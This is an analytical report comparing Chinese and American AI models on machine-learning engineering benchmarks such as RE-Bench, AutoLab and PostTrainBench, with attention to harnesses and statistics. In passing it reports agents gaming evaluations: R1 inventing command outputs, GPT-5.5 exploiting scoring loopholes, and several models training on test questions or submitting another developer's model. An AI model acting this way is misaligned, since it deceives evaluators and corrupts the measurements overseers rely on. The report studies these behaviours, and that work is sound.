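With only six tasks, R1's overall score would suffer if it happened to be bad at two of them, and a different six might have given a different match. METR ran R1 at least seven times on each task and most other models at least four times. A 16-hour budget corresponds to 32 half-hour runs, so for some tasks METR may have had to estimate the best of 32 from far fewer. V3 and R1 also share an underlying model, so the second result adds little independent confirmation of the first.

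The models didn't all use the same harness either. On RE-Bench, METR ran R1 in a harness called AIDE, with R1 writing the code and V3 giving feedback. The Claude models used a variant of the Flock harness, and o1 worked in two-hour stretches when it had two hours or more. METR was trying to find a setup that suited each model, which makes sense for measuring a model's best performance, but some of the difference between models may come from their setups.

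A later experiment suggests how large such effects can be. When METR moved its time-horizon tests to new software in 2026, it ran five models on the same tasks in both the old and new systems. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Random variation between runs explains part of these changes, but at a doubling time of 109 days, they equal about two months of frontier progress for GPT-4o and one and a half for Sonnet 4.5. Similar errors on RE-Bench could account for a good part of a four-month excess.

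Elicitation is a bigger concern because METR put less effort into it on RE-Bench than on the general tasks. For the general tasks, METR used a separate set of practice tasks to improve R1's harness and made noticeable gains in less than a week. The final harness, a version of Triframe, has the model write a plan and then propose six commands, three that follow the plan and three that ignore it. The model rates each command twice, and the harness runs the one with the highest average. RE-Bench had no practice tasks. If R1 needed more help than the American models, the weaker elicitation would have lowered its RE-Bench score more than its general score and made the excess lag look longer than it was.

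R1 seemed to need help. METR saw it invent the output of commands it had never run, and sometimes give no command, or several, when the harness required exactly one. It was also bad at recovering from mistakes. After writing a bug, it would repeatedly try and fail to fix it, when starting over might have worked better. METR speculated that basic training in agent work could significantly improve the model's abilities. If so, DeepSeek could have closed much of the gap without learning anything new about AI research.

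Poor tool use would have hurt R1 on the general tasks too, though, so it can explain the excess lag only if it hurt R1 more on RE-Bench. That's plausible, since an agent on RE-Bench keeps modifying the same program, and one that can't fix its own bugs will soon stop making progress. Slow responses are a less likely explanation. RE-Bench limits time, and R1 took a long time to think, but METR found that it divided its time between thinking and running commands much as other models did.

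The general suite included all seven RE-Bench tasks, so the two scores partly measured the same thing. This flaw probably made the excess lag look smaller. The seven tasks were 9% of the suite but at least 14% of its weight, because METR gave less weight to tasks that came in large groups of similar ones. The effect was probably minor, however, because a model with a horizon of about half an hour fails most tasks that take an expert eight hours, and its rivals at the time failed most of them too.

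The DeepSeek models of early 2025 were probably weaker at research engineering than their general scores suggested. It is much less clear that the difference was as large as four months, or that it reflected anything specific to research.

### What METR has measured since

On 27 June 2025, METR reported on newer DeepSeek models and some of Alibaba's Qwen models. According to PulseAugur, METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as frontier models from late 2024, which puts them roughly half a year behind. But METR combined RE-Bench with two other sets of tasks to estimate a single time horizon for each model. This is useful for estimating the general lag on agent work, but it can't show whether the lag on research engineering was longer.

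The same limitation applies to Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which METR added to its time-horizon chart on 19 November 2025, 13 days after the model's release. The chart draws on RE-Bench and other tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

*louismegatron's shortform*, an outside forum analysis of the Kimi data, mistakenly argued that Chinese models could match the best American ones on METR's tasks by trying twice. It used the same formula as best-of-k scoring and assumed that a failed attempt doesn't change the chance that the next one will succeed. Under that assumption, if a follower succeeds 30% of the time and a frontier model 50%, two attempts bring the follower to 51%.

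METR's data contradict that assumption. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed ones, its overall success rate would be 50%. A second attempt at each task would raise that to only 58%, compared with 75% if all attempts were independent.

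Kimi K2 Thinking had the same problem as the frontier models, but at shorter task lengths. According to the discussion in *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, the analyst rechecked the results for individual tasks after a reader objected, and conceded that the method was flawed. Beyond a certain task length, Kimi K2 almost always failed, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could still succeed. More attempts wouldn't have helped Kimi K2 much on those tasks. This fits AISI's finding that followers fall further behind on long cyberattacks than on short hacking tasks, but the result covers a mixture of skills and doesn't isolate research engineering.

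These tests also include few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR's curve gave it a horizon of only 59 minutes because the model failed every task lasting two to four hours. It warns against using so few samples to compare open and closed models.

METR's current suite, introduced in January 2026, has more tasks, including 31 that take eight hours or more, up from 14. But METR re-tested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out some because they had been far from the frontier when they were released. None of the re-tested models was Chinese. The chart's update log has no new Chinese model between Kimi K2 Thinking and 8 May 2026, although METR kept adding models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

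R1 also seems to be the last follower for which METR published a separate RE-Bench score. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluation reports up to 22 September 2026. The last one on a follower is the June 2025 report on DeepSeek and Qwen, so by that September date METR had not repeated its early comparison for 2026 followers such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. METR's latest assessment of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), came out later, on 20 November, and may include a newer measurement.

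## Do followers trail further on machine-learning engineering tasks?

METR's early tests suggested that DeepSeek's models lagged further behind in research engineering than in other skills. Tests of newer models mostly don't show this extra lag for the strongest followers. On several machine-learning engineering tests in 2026, the best Chinese models came close to American models that were one to four months older, so their lag was about the same as their general lag, or smaller. Weaker followers did much worse, largely because they got good results less reliably.

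The most detailed evidence comes from *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, August 2026), which compared seven models on 36 long tasks. The tasks come from AutoLab, a benchmark that Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced two months earlier.

### How an AutoLab task works

Each task gives the agent a program that works but performs badly, and 2 to 12 hours to improve it. The agent can edit the code, run it and check its progress with a test script, but the final score comes from a separate hidden test. Seven tasks involve developing AI models, for example by choosing training data or fitting a scaling law. Another 15 involve speeding up ordinary software, ten are algorithmic puzzles, and four require fast GPU programs written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for its chips.

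When the goal is speed, the score is

s = ½ · log(m_B / m) / log(m_B / m_R),

where m is the running time of the agent's program, m_B that of the starting program and m_R that of a human expert's solution. An agent that matches the expert scores 0.5, and scores stop at 0 and 1.

One task is to speed up attention, an operation at the core of language models, on an ordinary processor. The starting program takes about 750 milliseconds and the expert's takes 100. Claude Opus 4.6 made 44 rounds of changes in about 40 minutes and cut the time to 18 milliseconds, for a score of 0.93. Two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5, stopped improving at 50 to 80 milliseconds, for scores of 0.56 to 0.67.

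Scores on tasks with a bounded quality measure are instead linear, from 0 for the starting program to 1 for the expert's. An average of 0.7 across all 36 tasks therefore doesn't mean 70% of an expert's performance.

### Average scores and best scores

Li and colleagues gave each model three attempts at every task, 756 runs in total, and finished on 10 July. All the models ran in the same harness, Anthropic's Claude Code. Ten of the 13 authors work at Meituan, the Chinese delivery company that makes LongCat-2.0, one of the seven models tested. LongCat came sixth, so there is no obvious sign that the authors favoured it.

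The table gives each model's average over its three runs and the average of its best run on each task. The last four columns break down the three-run average by type of task.

| Model | Average | Best of three | Model development | Ordinary software | Puzzles | CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.790 | 0.785 | 0.675 | 0.852 | 0.617 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.682 | 0.757 | 0.641 | 0.622 | 0.881 | 0.476 |
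| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.772 | 0.623 | 0.584 | 0.879 | 0.493 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.750 | 0.645 | 0.590 | 0.816 | 0.490 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.587 | 0.729 | 0.567 | 0.512 | 0.793 | 0.386 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 0.674 | 0.614 | 0.484 | 0.785 | 0.301 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.502 | 0.668 | 0.529 | 0.415 | 0.731 | 0.214 |

The top and bottom models differ by 0.237 on average scores but by only 0.122 on best scores. Differences in reliability would produce this pattern. For example, if one model scores 0.8 on every run and another scores 0.8 on half its runs and 0 on the rest, their averages are 0.8 and 0.4. With three attempts, the second model has a 7 in 8 chance of at least one good run, so its best score averages 0.7. The gap is therefore 0.4 on average scores but only 0.1 on best scores.

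DeepSeek V4 Pro often spoiled its own good work, so its average score fell from 0.623 at the best point in each run to 0.502 at the end. Li and colleagues then had each model write a short file of lessons from one finished task and use it on other tasks. On 19 tasks, DeepSeek's average rose by 0.093, and the number of its runs that scored zero fell from 13 out of 57 to none. Its notes covered checking the task's rules, testing, and undoing changes that made things worse. Opus 4.7 had little to gain from such advice, and its average barely moved. At least some of DeepSeek's shortfall therefore comes from working habits, which may be easier to fix than a lack of knowledge about machine learning.

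Keeping the best of several runs can also make up for unreliability cheaply. A DeepSeek run cost $4.30 on average and a GPT-5.5 run $16.50, so three DeepSeek runs cost less than one GPT-5.5 run, and the best of the three scored about the same (0.668 against 0.663). This comparison slightly overstates DeepSeek's performance, because the best run was chosen using the hidden test and a real user would have only the local script. Keeping the best of three also wouldn't help much with a training run that takes weeks, because running it three times would be too expensive.

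### Where the gaps are widest

The gap between the highest and lowest model averages is 2.7 times as large on CUDA tasks (0.403) as on puzzles (0.150). In log-odds, which are only a rough approximation for scores like these, it is 1.8 times as large (1.8 versus 1.0).

The three American models beat the four Chinese ones by an average of 0.05 on puzzles, 0.10 on model development, 0.11 on ordinary software and 0.19 on CUDA. This order is consistent with an excess lag in research engineering, since the puzzles resemble research engineering least. But these are capability gaps on one date, so they don't translate directly into months of lag. The CUDA gap also comes from only four tasks, none of which is a neural-network operation. Two involve cryptography, one involves compression, and one involves aligning three-dimensional scans.

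The seven model-development tasks are the closest to research engineering. The American lead on them comes mostly from Anthropic, whose Opus 4.7 scores 0.785. The next four models, two American and two Chinese, all score between 0.614 and 0.645. On best-of-three scores, Kimi K2.7 Code (0.806) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.750) beat GPT-5.5 (0.738).

GPT-5.5's scores may also be too high. Li and colleagues examined each model's best solution to each task and found 16 that exploited a loophole in the scoring. GPT-5.5 produced eight of these, more than a fifth of its 36 best solutions.

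### How much depends on the harness

Only Opus 4.7 was working in its own developer's harness, Claude Code. To see how much this mattered, Li and colleagues repeated the 36 tasks with GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex CLI and Kimi K2.7 Code in Moonshot's equivalent. GPT-5.5's average score rose by 0.019 and Kimi's by 0.055, which nearly halved the gap between them, from 0.076 to 0.040. Best-of-three scores hardly changed. Testing every model in Claude Code therefore makes at least one follower look less reliable than it is.

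Xu and colleagues found much larger effects with simpler harnesses. On 25 tasks that need no GPU, Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 in a lightweight harness and 0.64 in one with instructions to keep optimising and not to submit its first attempt. GPT-5.4 did best in the lightweight harness, where it beat Kimi easily, and slightly worse in the persistent one, where Kimi beat it.

The main results of Xu and colleagues, from a third harness called Terminus 2, show how badly this could distort a measured lag. Opus 4.6 led with 0.68, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.36, behind models from four Chinese developers (Moonshot, Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek). Xu and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's score mainly to its tendency to stop with hours left. DeepSeek V4 Pro instead thought for so long in 9 of its 12 CUDA runs that it took fewer than ten actions before time ran out, and it scored zero on all four CUDA tasks. Only open-weight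 models ran out of time in this way.

The two studies have two models in common, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gemini scored 0.50 in Terminus 2 and 0.652 in Claude Code, while DeepSeek scored 0.38 and 0.502. The gap between them grew only slightly, from 0.12 to 0.15. Harnesses clearly change the scores, but they don't always change the gap between two models much.

### How far behind is GLM-5.2?

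GLM-5.2 finished second, just ahead of GPT-5.5. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, according to Epoch AI, and GPT-5.5 came out in April, so the lag on this test looks like about two months. GLM-5.2's general lag was 3.4 months on the Artificial Analysis index and about six months on CAISI's combined benchmarks. Its excess lag would then be between minus one and minus four months, making AI research engineering one of its stronger skills.

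That estimate is probably too favourable. GLM-5.2 leads GPT-5.5 by only 0.019, and GPT-5.5 gained the same amount by moving to its own harness. A different set of tasks could also easily have reversed the order. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 36 tasks would have a standard error of 0.033, which is larger than the lead.

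A bigger problem is that Li and colleagues didn't test Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, more than four months before GLM-5.2 came out. It scored 0.68 in Terminus 2, where Gemini and DeepSeek scored 0.12 to 0.15 lower than in Claude Code, so it would very likely have matched GLM-5.2's 0.682 in Claude Code. If so, the lag on AutoLab is at least four months, and the excess lag is between minus two months and plus one, or more if an even older Claude model could have matched that score.

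GLM-5.2's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro on AutoLab is less surprising, because GLM-5.2 was already ahead of Google's models on general ability. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a general score of 51, which until then only Anthropic and OpenAI models had reached.

The AutoLab results are not enough to estimate how far the weaker followers lag. DeepSeek V4 Pro finished below every American model in the August comparison, and the oldest of those was from February 2026. It might perform as well on these tasks as an American model from late 2025 or from much earlier, but neither study included one that old.

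### MLE-bench and the trouble with 22 competitions

OpenAI's benchmark MLE-bench tests AI agents on past machine-learning contests from the website Kaggle. In each contest, the agent gets the data, trains a model and submits predictions. It wins a medal if its entry would have ranked high enough among the human entries. The Lite version has 22 of these contests.

In March 2026, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a medal rate of 66.6% for its M2.7 model. It listed Opus 4.6 at 75.7%, GPT-5.4 at 71.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro level with M2.7. M2.7 had three attempts of 24 hours each, in a harness that MiniMax built. After each round, the agent wrote notes, criticised its own results and used both to plan the next round. MiniMax doesn't say which harness the other models used or who ran them. AutoLab scores vary so much with the harness that a difference in harness alone could explain the gaps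 between these models.

Chance could also explain these gaps. Each model made three attempts at each of 22 contests, or 66 attempts in all. The percentages correspond to 44 medals for M2.7, 47 for GPT-5.4 and 50 for Opus 4.6, so M2.7 trails the leader by six medals.

If a model wins a medal with probability p in each of n independent contests, the standard error of its medal rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

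With 22 contests, the standard error is 10 percentage points for M2.7 and 9 for Opus 4.6. The standard error of the difference between them is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 14 points, which is larger than the measured difference of 9 points.

Repeating the contests reduces the uncertainty somewhat. If all 66 attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would fall to about 8 points, and the 95% range would run from M2.7 being 6 points ahead to 24 points behind. The real uncertainty is larger because attempts at the same contest tend to have similar results. Comparing the models contest by contest would reduce it, since some contests are easy for all models, but MiniMax published only totals. With one attempt at each, it would take nearly 200 contests for a 9-point gap to be twice its standard error.

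Even a precise score gap would be hard to convert into months of lag. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both came out in February 2026, and their scores on this test differ by as much as those of Opus 4.6 and M2.7.

AutoLab offers an independent check on MiniMax's claim. Xu and colleagues found that M2.7 tied for last overall, with a score of 0.27. But on the seven model-development tasks it scored 0.42, above GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its best-of-three score there (0.64) was second only to Opus 4.6 (0.72). M2.7 does seem unusually good at training models, given its overall level. It was near the bottom at making programs run faster. On office work, Artificial Analysis rated it 112 Elo points below Opus 4.6, which means judges would prefer Opus 4.6's work about two times in three.

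### WeirdML, a private test

WeirdML tests whether a model can handle machine-learning problems that don't fit a standard recipe. In one task from WeirdML's first version, the model gets 512 points on a plane, most of which may be noise, and must train a classifier to tell whether the rest form a circle, a square, a triangle, a pentagon or a star. In another, it must train a classifier to put nine shuffled pieces of a picture back in order, with only 1,000 training examples. A good engineer would notice that the training examples can be reassembled into whole pictures, flipped or shifted, and cut up again to make many more examples. None of the early models seemed to come up with this method.

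In WeirdML, the model writes a program, and the test runs it on a single GPU for up to ten minutes and returns the output and accuracy. The model gets five submissions, and the best one counts. Because the model has no tools and no long plan to keep track of, WeirdML measures knowledge of machine learning more directly than AutoLab does.

Followers did badly on this benchmark at first. On its first version, DeepSeek V3 averaged 37%, about the same as GPT-4o (36%) and far below the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (51%). This roughly agrees with METR's finding that V3 was weaker at research engineering than its general ability suggested. After OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai all fell short of the o1 level for at least 11 months. DeepSeek R1 had matched o1-preview on parts of several other benchmarks after only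 4.3 months.

Håvard Tveit Ihle, who runs WeirdML, converted its scores into time horizons in *WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026). He found that the frontier horizon doubled about every five months, from roughly 6 hours for o1-preview to 38 hours (range 22 to 62) for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. At that pace, a model nine months behind would have a horizon about 3.5 times shorter, or 11 hours, close to that of OpenAI's o3-pro in June 2025.

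Nine months is the middle of the latest estimate for private tests. *How far behind are open models* (2026), a 17-benchmark analysis by the people who run WeirdML, puts open models 8 to 10 months behind on such tests. WeirdML is one of the eight private tests in the analysis, but most of that estimate comes from private tests of other skills, such as mathematics and visual puzzles. If WeirdML's lag is typical of the group, the lag is long because the test is private, and followers have no extra weakness in machine learning. WeirdML is also one of the better-run tests in the set, because one person runs every model in the same harness and takes no scores from developers.

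A newer version of WeirdML gives models a full agent harness. This raised the scores of two American models, Opus 4.7 by 11.5 points and GPT-5.5 by 3.3. The gains came mostly because the models came close to the best known score more often, though they seldom beat it. If followers' main weakness is the unreliability that AutoLab found, they have the most room to improve in this way.

### Kimi K3 on GPU kernels

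KernelBench tests whether a model can write faster GPU kernels to replace a piece of neural-network code. In July 2026, scaling01 placed Kimi K3 at the frontier on this test, together with Claude Fable 5, which had come out 37 days earlier. This early assessment followed a single day of benchmarking, and scaling01 gave no scores.

If it holds up, it was a large improvement for Moonshot. Wizwand's *Kernel Generation on KernelBench Level 3 (Hard)*, which collects published scores, lists a March 2026 comparison in which all the models used the same framework. Opus 4.6 wrote correct kernels for 98% of the problems and ran faster than the original code on 62%. The earlier Kimi K2.5 scored 74% and 38%. (Its row is identical to that of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, so one of the two may be a copying error.) DeepSeek's V3.2 Speciale got 90% right but was faster on just 32%, and a research team saves computing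 time only when the kernels are faster.

Kimi K3's result seems to conflict with AutoLab, where CUDA had the widest spread of any category. The difference could be due to the model, since Li and colleagues tested K2.7 Code, a more incremental Moonshot release, before K3 existed. It could also be due to the problems, since KernelBench is public, well known and covers standard neural-network operations, so developers can practise on very similar problems. Few developers have a reason to practise writing GPU programs for elliptic-curve cryptography.

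### The excess lag across the tests

The table shows each follower's lag on the test minus its general lag. For M2.7, which has no general lag figure of its own, it uses the average for open-weight models in early 2026, which Epoch AI put at four months, or six under its stricter rule.

| Test | Follower | Lag on the test | General lag | Excess lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML, 2025 | best open-weight models | over 11 months | 4.3 months | over 6 months |
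| MLE-bench Lite, March 2026 | MiniMax M2.7 | about 1 month | 4 to 6 months | −5 to −3 months |
| AutoLab, June–July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 2 to over 4 months | 3.4 to 6 months | −4 to +1 months |
| KernelBench, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | about 1 month | 4.4 to 5.3 months | −4 to −3 months |

Averaging these rows would be a mistake. The large positive figure compares the lag on a private test with a general lag based partly on public tests. The two clearly negative figures probably reflect the selection of tests on which the models did well. MiniMax chose to publish its MLE-bench result, and scaling01 picked KernelBench as an example of where K3 was strongest.

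AutoLab deserves the most weight because Li and colleagues used an existing set of tasks, tested roughly the latest model from each developer, and published results for all of them. Once we account for Opus 4.6, GLM-5.2's excess lag on AutoLab is close to zero, give or take at least a couple of months. An excess lag of four months, like the one METR's tests implied for DeepSeek R1, therefore seems unlikely for the best follower of mid-2026 on automatically scored tasks that take hours.

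The case for an excess lag is stronger for the other followers. Kimi K2.7 Code, LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were all furthest behind the American models on CUDA, and all three were less consistent than GLM-5.2. Testing a few American models from 2025 on the same 36 tasks would show how many months behind these followers are.

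## Do followers trail further at training language models?

Most of the tasks so far involved speeding up programs or training small, specialised models. On PostTrainBench, agents train language models, so of these tests it is the closest to the work that would feed back into AI progress. Followers did badly on it in early 2026. By July, the two best follower models had overtaken the American models released in April, so followers' lag on this test is probably no greater than their general lag.

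Post-training is the training a language model gets after pretraining. A pretrained or "base" model only continues text, so when given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions. Developers fix this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect thousands of requests with good responses and adjust the model's weights to make such responses more likely. Reinforcement learning often follows. The result is an "instruct" model, the kind people chat with.

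### One run, start to finish

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent ten hours and one Nvidia H100 GPU to train a small base model for a target benchmark and submit it. The agent can search the web and download data, but it gets no starter code, training data or recommended settings. The four base models have 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and the seven benchmarks cover mathematics, science, programming, creative writing, health advice and function calling (writing correctly formatted commands for other software). Each model is paired with each benchmark, for 28 pairs in total.

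In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The base model solved none of the 20 problems Opus 4.5 tried it on. Opus 4.5 then searched for a dataset and wrote a training program that filtered out anything resembling HumanEval's problems. Its first training job used 203,178 examples and would have taken almost 15 hours. The job timed out with less than four hours left. An experienced engineer would have avoided this by timing a few steps first. Opus 4.5 cut the data to 20,000 examples, tracked down a missing configuration file and got the model to 28.7%. A last round on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

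### How the scoring works

For each target benchmark i, Rank and colleagues average the agent's results over the four base models to get s_i. The overall score is a weighted average of the seven, with weights

w_i ∝ 1/(r_i − b_i),

where b_i is the average score of the untrained base models and r_i that of the official instruct versions. With these weights, closing the whole gap between base and instruct is worth the same on every benchmark, about 6.2 points. The base models score 7.5 overall and the official instruct models 51.1.

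Agents can train models that score higher than the developers' instruct models. The developers spent thousands of GPU-hours making those models good at many things, while an agent has to improve only one. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own instruct version.

The first points are the easiest to gain. Base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, and they score 18.1 without any training if the prompt includes a few worked examples. Rank and colleagues expected agents to get from 7.5 to around 30 fairly easily, mostly by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought approaching 50 would probably take harder methods, such as reinforcement learning or distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

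Agents may not train on the test questions, change the scoring program or submit a different model. A language model checks each run's code, and a run that breaks the rules gets the base model's score. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark as training data and repeated them ten times. Kimi K2.5, after several failed attempts, submitted Alibaba's finished instruct model. Opus 4.6 had the most violations, with 12 flags in 84 runs. Scores for both leaders and followers therefore reflect willingness to follow the rules as well as skill.

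### The results in March 2026

The table shows the March scores of selected models, split by harness. OpenCode is an open-source harness that works with models from many developers.

| Model | Developer's own harness | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 21.6 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 | 17.3 |
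| GLM-5 | – | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | – | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | – |
| MiniMax M2.5 | – | 9.5 |

Alibaba's Qwen3 Max, which Rank and colleagues ran in Claude Code, scored 7.4. Many of its runs lasted between half an hour and three hours and produced no usable model. Every Chinese model scored below 18.1, which the base models reach with a few examples and no training. GLM-5, the best of the Chinese models, improved on the base score by 6.4 points, compared with 15.7 for Opus 4.6.

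That is a wide capability gap, but the lag in months was short because the frontier was moving fast. Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, released two months later, scored twice that. GLM-5 came out in February 2026, about three months after the first tested American models to pass its score. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released on 27 January according to *Kimi K2 vs Claude Opus vs GPT-5 Coding 2026*, slightly beat Sonnet 4.5, a model four months older. By Epoch AI's measure, open-weight models' general capabilities lagged by an average of four to six months at the time. The true lags on PostTrainBench may be longer than three or four months, however, because Rank and colleagues tested no American model older than Sonnet 4.5.

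### How the harness changes the gap

GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 in OpenAI's Codex CLI but 7.7 in OpenCode, and the lower score is barely better than doing nothing. (Rank and colleagues give the Codex CLI score as 20.2 elsewhere in the paper.) Gemini 3 Pro lost about three points in OpenCode, and Opus 4.5 lost none.

The choice of harness matters because most of the Chinese models ran only in OpenCode. GPT-5.1 Codex Max beats GLM-5 by 5.8 points when it uses its own harness but loses by 6.2 when both use OpenCode. The harness doesn't explain the whole gap between the countries, though, because Gemini 3.1 Pro also ran in OpenCode and beat GLM-5 by 7.7 points. The OpenCode results for the Chinese models also come from single runs, while the leading agents had three. Scores from repeated runs typically varied by one to five points.

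A better harness can also help a follower more than a leader. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) turns what experienced engineers know about post-training into instructions and scripts for agents. The agent must check how the benchmark formats its questions before preparing any data, use one fixed training program, and do a small trial run before a large one. After each evaluation, it reads 15 randomly chosen answers and decides whether the data, the training or the answer format caused the failures. It also keeps a log so that it still knows hours later what it has tried.

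With these instructions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller relative of V4 Pro, rose from 12.1 to 19.6 in OpenCode. GPT-5.4 rose from 19.7 to 23.4 in OpenCode and from 23.2 to 26.9 in Codex CLI. The gap between the two models therefore depends heavily on the setup:

| Setup | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI, DeepSeek in OpenCode | 23.2 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| Both in OpenCode | 19.7 | 12.1 | 7.6 |
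| Both in OpenCode with AutoTrainess | 23.4 | 19.6 | 3.8 |

The gap is three times as large when each model runs in the harness its users would probably choose as when the models run in the same harness with good instructions. Much of DeepSeek's shortfall seems to come from poor working habits, as on AutoLab.

Some instructions contribute more to the gains than others. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, GPT-5.4 scored 26.7 without AutoTrainess and 32.6 with it. When Yu and colleagues removed only the part on training, the score fell to 20.2, below the score without AutoTrainess. Either the parts depend on one another or the scores are noisy. There is some evidence of noise. GPT-5.4's CLI-only score of 23.2 is three points higher than Rank and colleagues measured in the same harness, even though Yu and colleagues used a slower chip, Nvidia's H20.

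### The lag since March

PostTrainBench has changed twice since the paper. Version 1.1, in July 2026, tightened the defences against cheating, and version 1.2 followed in September. *TrainExplorer* (2026), by researchers at Alibaba and several Chinese research institutions, reports scores under version 1.1. Two of its models also have March scores. GPT-5.4 went from 20.2 in March to 19.0 under version 1.1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 21.6 to 22.0. Most of their results on individual benchmarks are identical in the two versions, so the old runs were probably rescored rather than repeated. The changes are small enough to put the March and version 1.1 scores in one series.

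| Score | First American model | First open-weight follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 2 months |
| 15 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | up to 7 months |
| 20 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | up to 6 months |
| 25 | Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 2 months |
| 30 | Claude Opus 4.8, between April and June 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | under 2 months |
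| 35 | GPT-5.6 Sol, by July 2026 | none in a standard harness | still open |

The lag averages roughly four months across the five completed rows. The two long lags are upper limits, because the series has no open-weight model between GLM-5 and GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, might have passed 15 or 20 if someone had tested it.

GPT-5.6 Sol scores 36.2, the highest of any American model in the *TrainExplorer* comparison. It may not be the leader, since the comparison leaves out Claude Fable 5, which also has official runs. LLM Stats' *PostTrainBench* page lists a score of 37.1 for MiniMax M3, a follower model, which would close the gap in the last row of the table. But that score is unconfirmed, because the page lists no other model and the *TrainExplorer* comparison doesn't include M3.

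Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 scored almost the same, 32.0 and 31.7. Both beat Opus 4.7 (28.6) and GPT-5.5 (27.2) and fell just short of Opus 4.8 (32.9). K3 beat Opus 4.8 on five of the seven targets but scored lower overall, mainly because it averaged 9.7% on function calling, compared with 47.1% for Opus 4.8. If it had matched Opus 4.8 there, its overall score would have been 34.8. Function-calling results are erratic because the public copy of that benchmark labels its test questions as training data. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on those questions, and each of those runs was disqualified. K3's low score could reflect disqualified runs, failed training or both.

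GLM-5.2 was less than two months behind Opus 4.8 on PostTrainBench, and its general lag was between 3.4 and six months, so its excess lag is between about minus one and minus six months. Kimi K3 was one to three months behind on PostTrainBench, with a general lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months on the Epoch index, so its excess lag is between about minus one and minus four months. The difference may be slightly larger because scaling01 included PostTrainBench in the index calculation for K3. Differences in harness also affect these calculations, because Epoch AI takes the scores on its *PostTrainBench* page from the public leaderboard and records the harness without adjusting for it.

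Random variation can't easily explain these negative numbers. GLM-5.2's lag on PostTrainBench would be as long as its shortest general lag only if GLM-5.2 were no better than GPT-5.4, which scored almost 13 points lower.

### Were the American models at their best?

By the summer, the harness problem had partly reversed. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 ran in Claude Code, a stronger harness than the one their predecessors had in March. OpenAI's models tended to quit early. GPT-5.3 Codex, on its high setting, averaged 1 hour and 39 minutes of its ten hours. The PostTrainBench website has separate entries for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in which a person told the agent to continue each time it stopped.

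In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran four models in Codex CLI, all with the AutoTrainess instructions and reminders to continue. GPT-5.4 scored 26.2, GPT-5.5 27.8, GLM-5.2 29.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 36.4. GLM-5.2's lead over GPT-5.4 shrank from 12.7 points to 3.3, which is small enough to be due to chance. If the two models are equally good, GLM-5.2's lag is 3.4 months, the same as on the Artificial Analysis index, so its excess lag on that measure is zero. Even this setup may have favoured the Chinese models, which ran at maximum reasoning effort while OpenAI's ran at medium.

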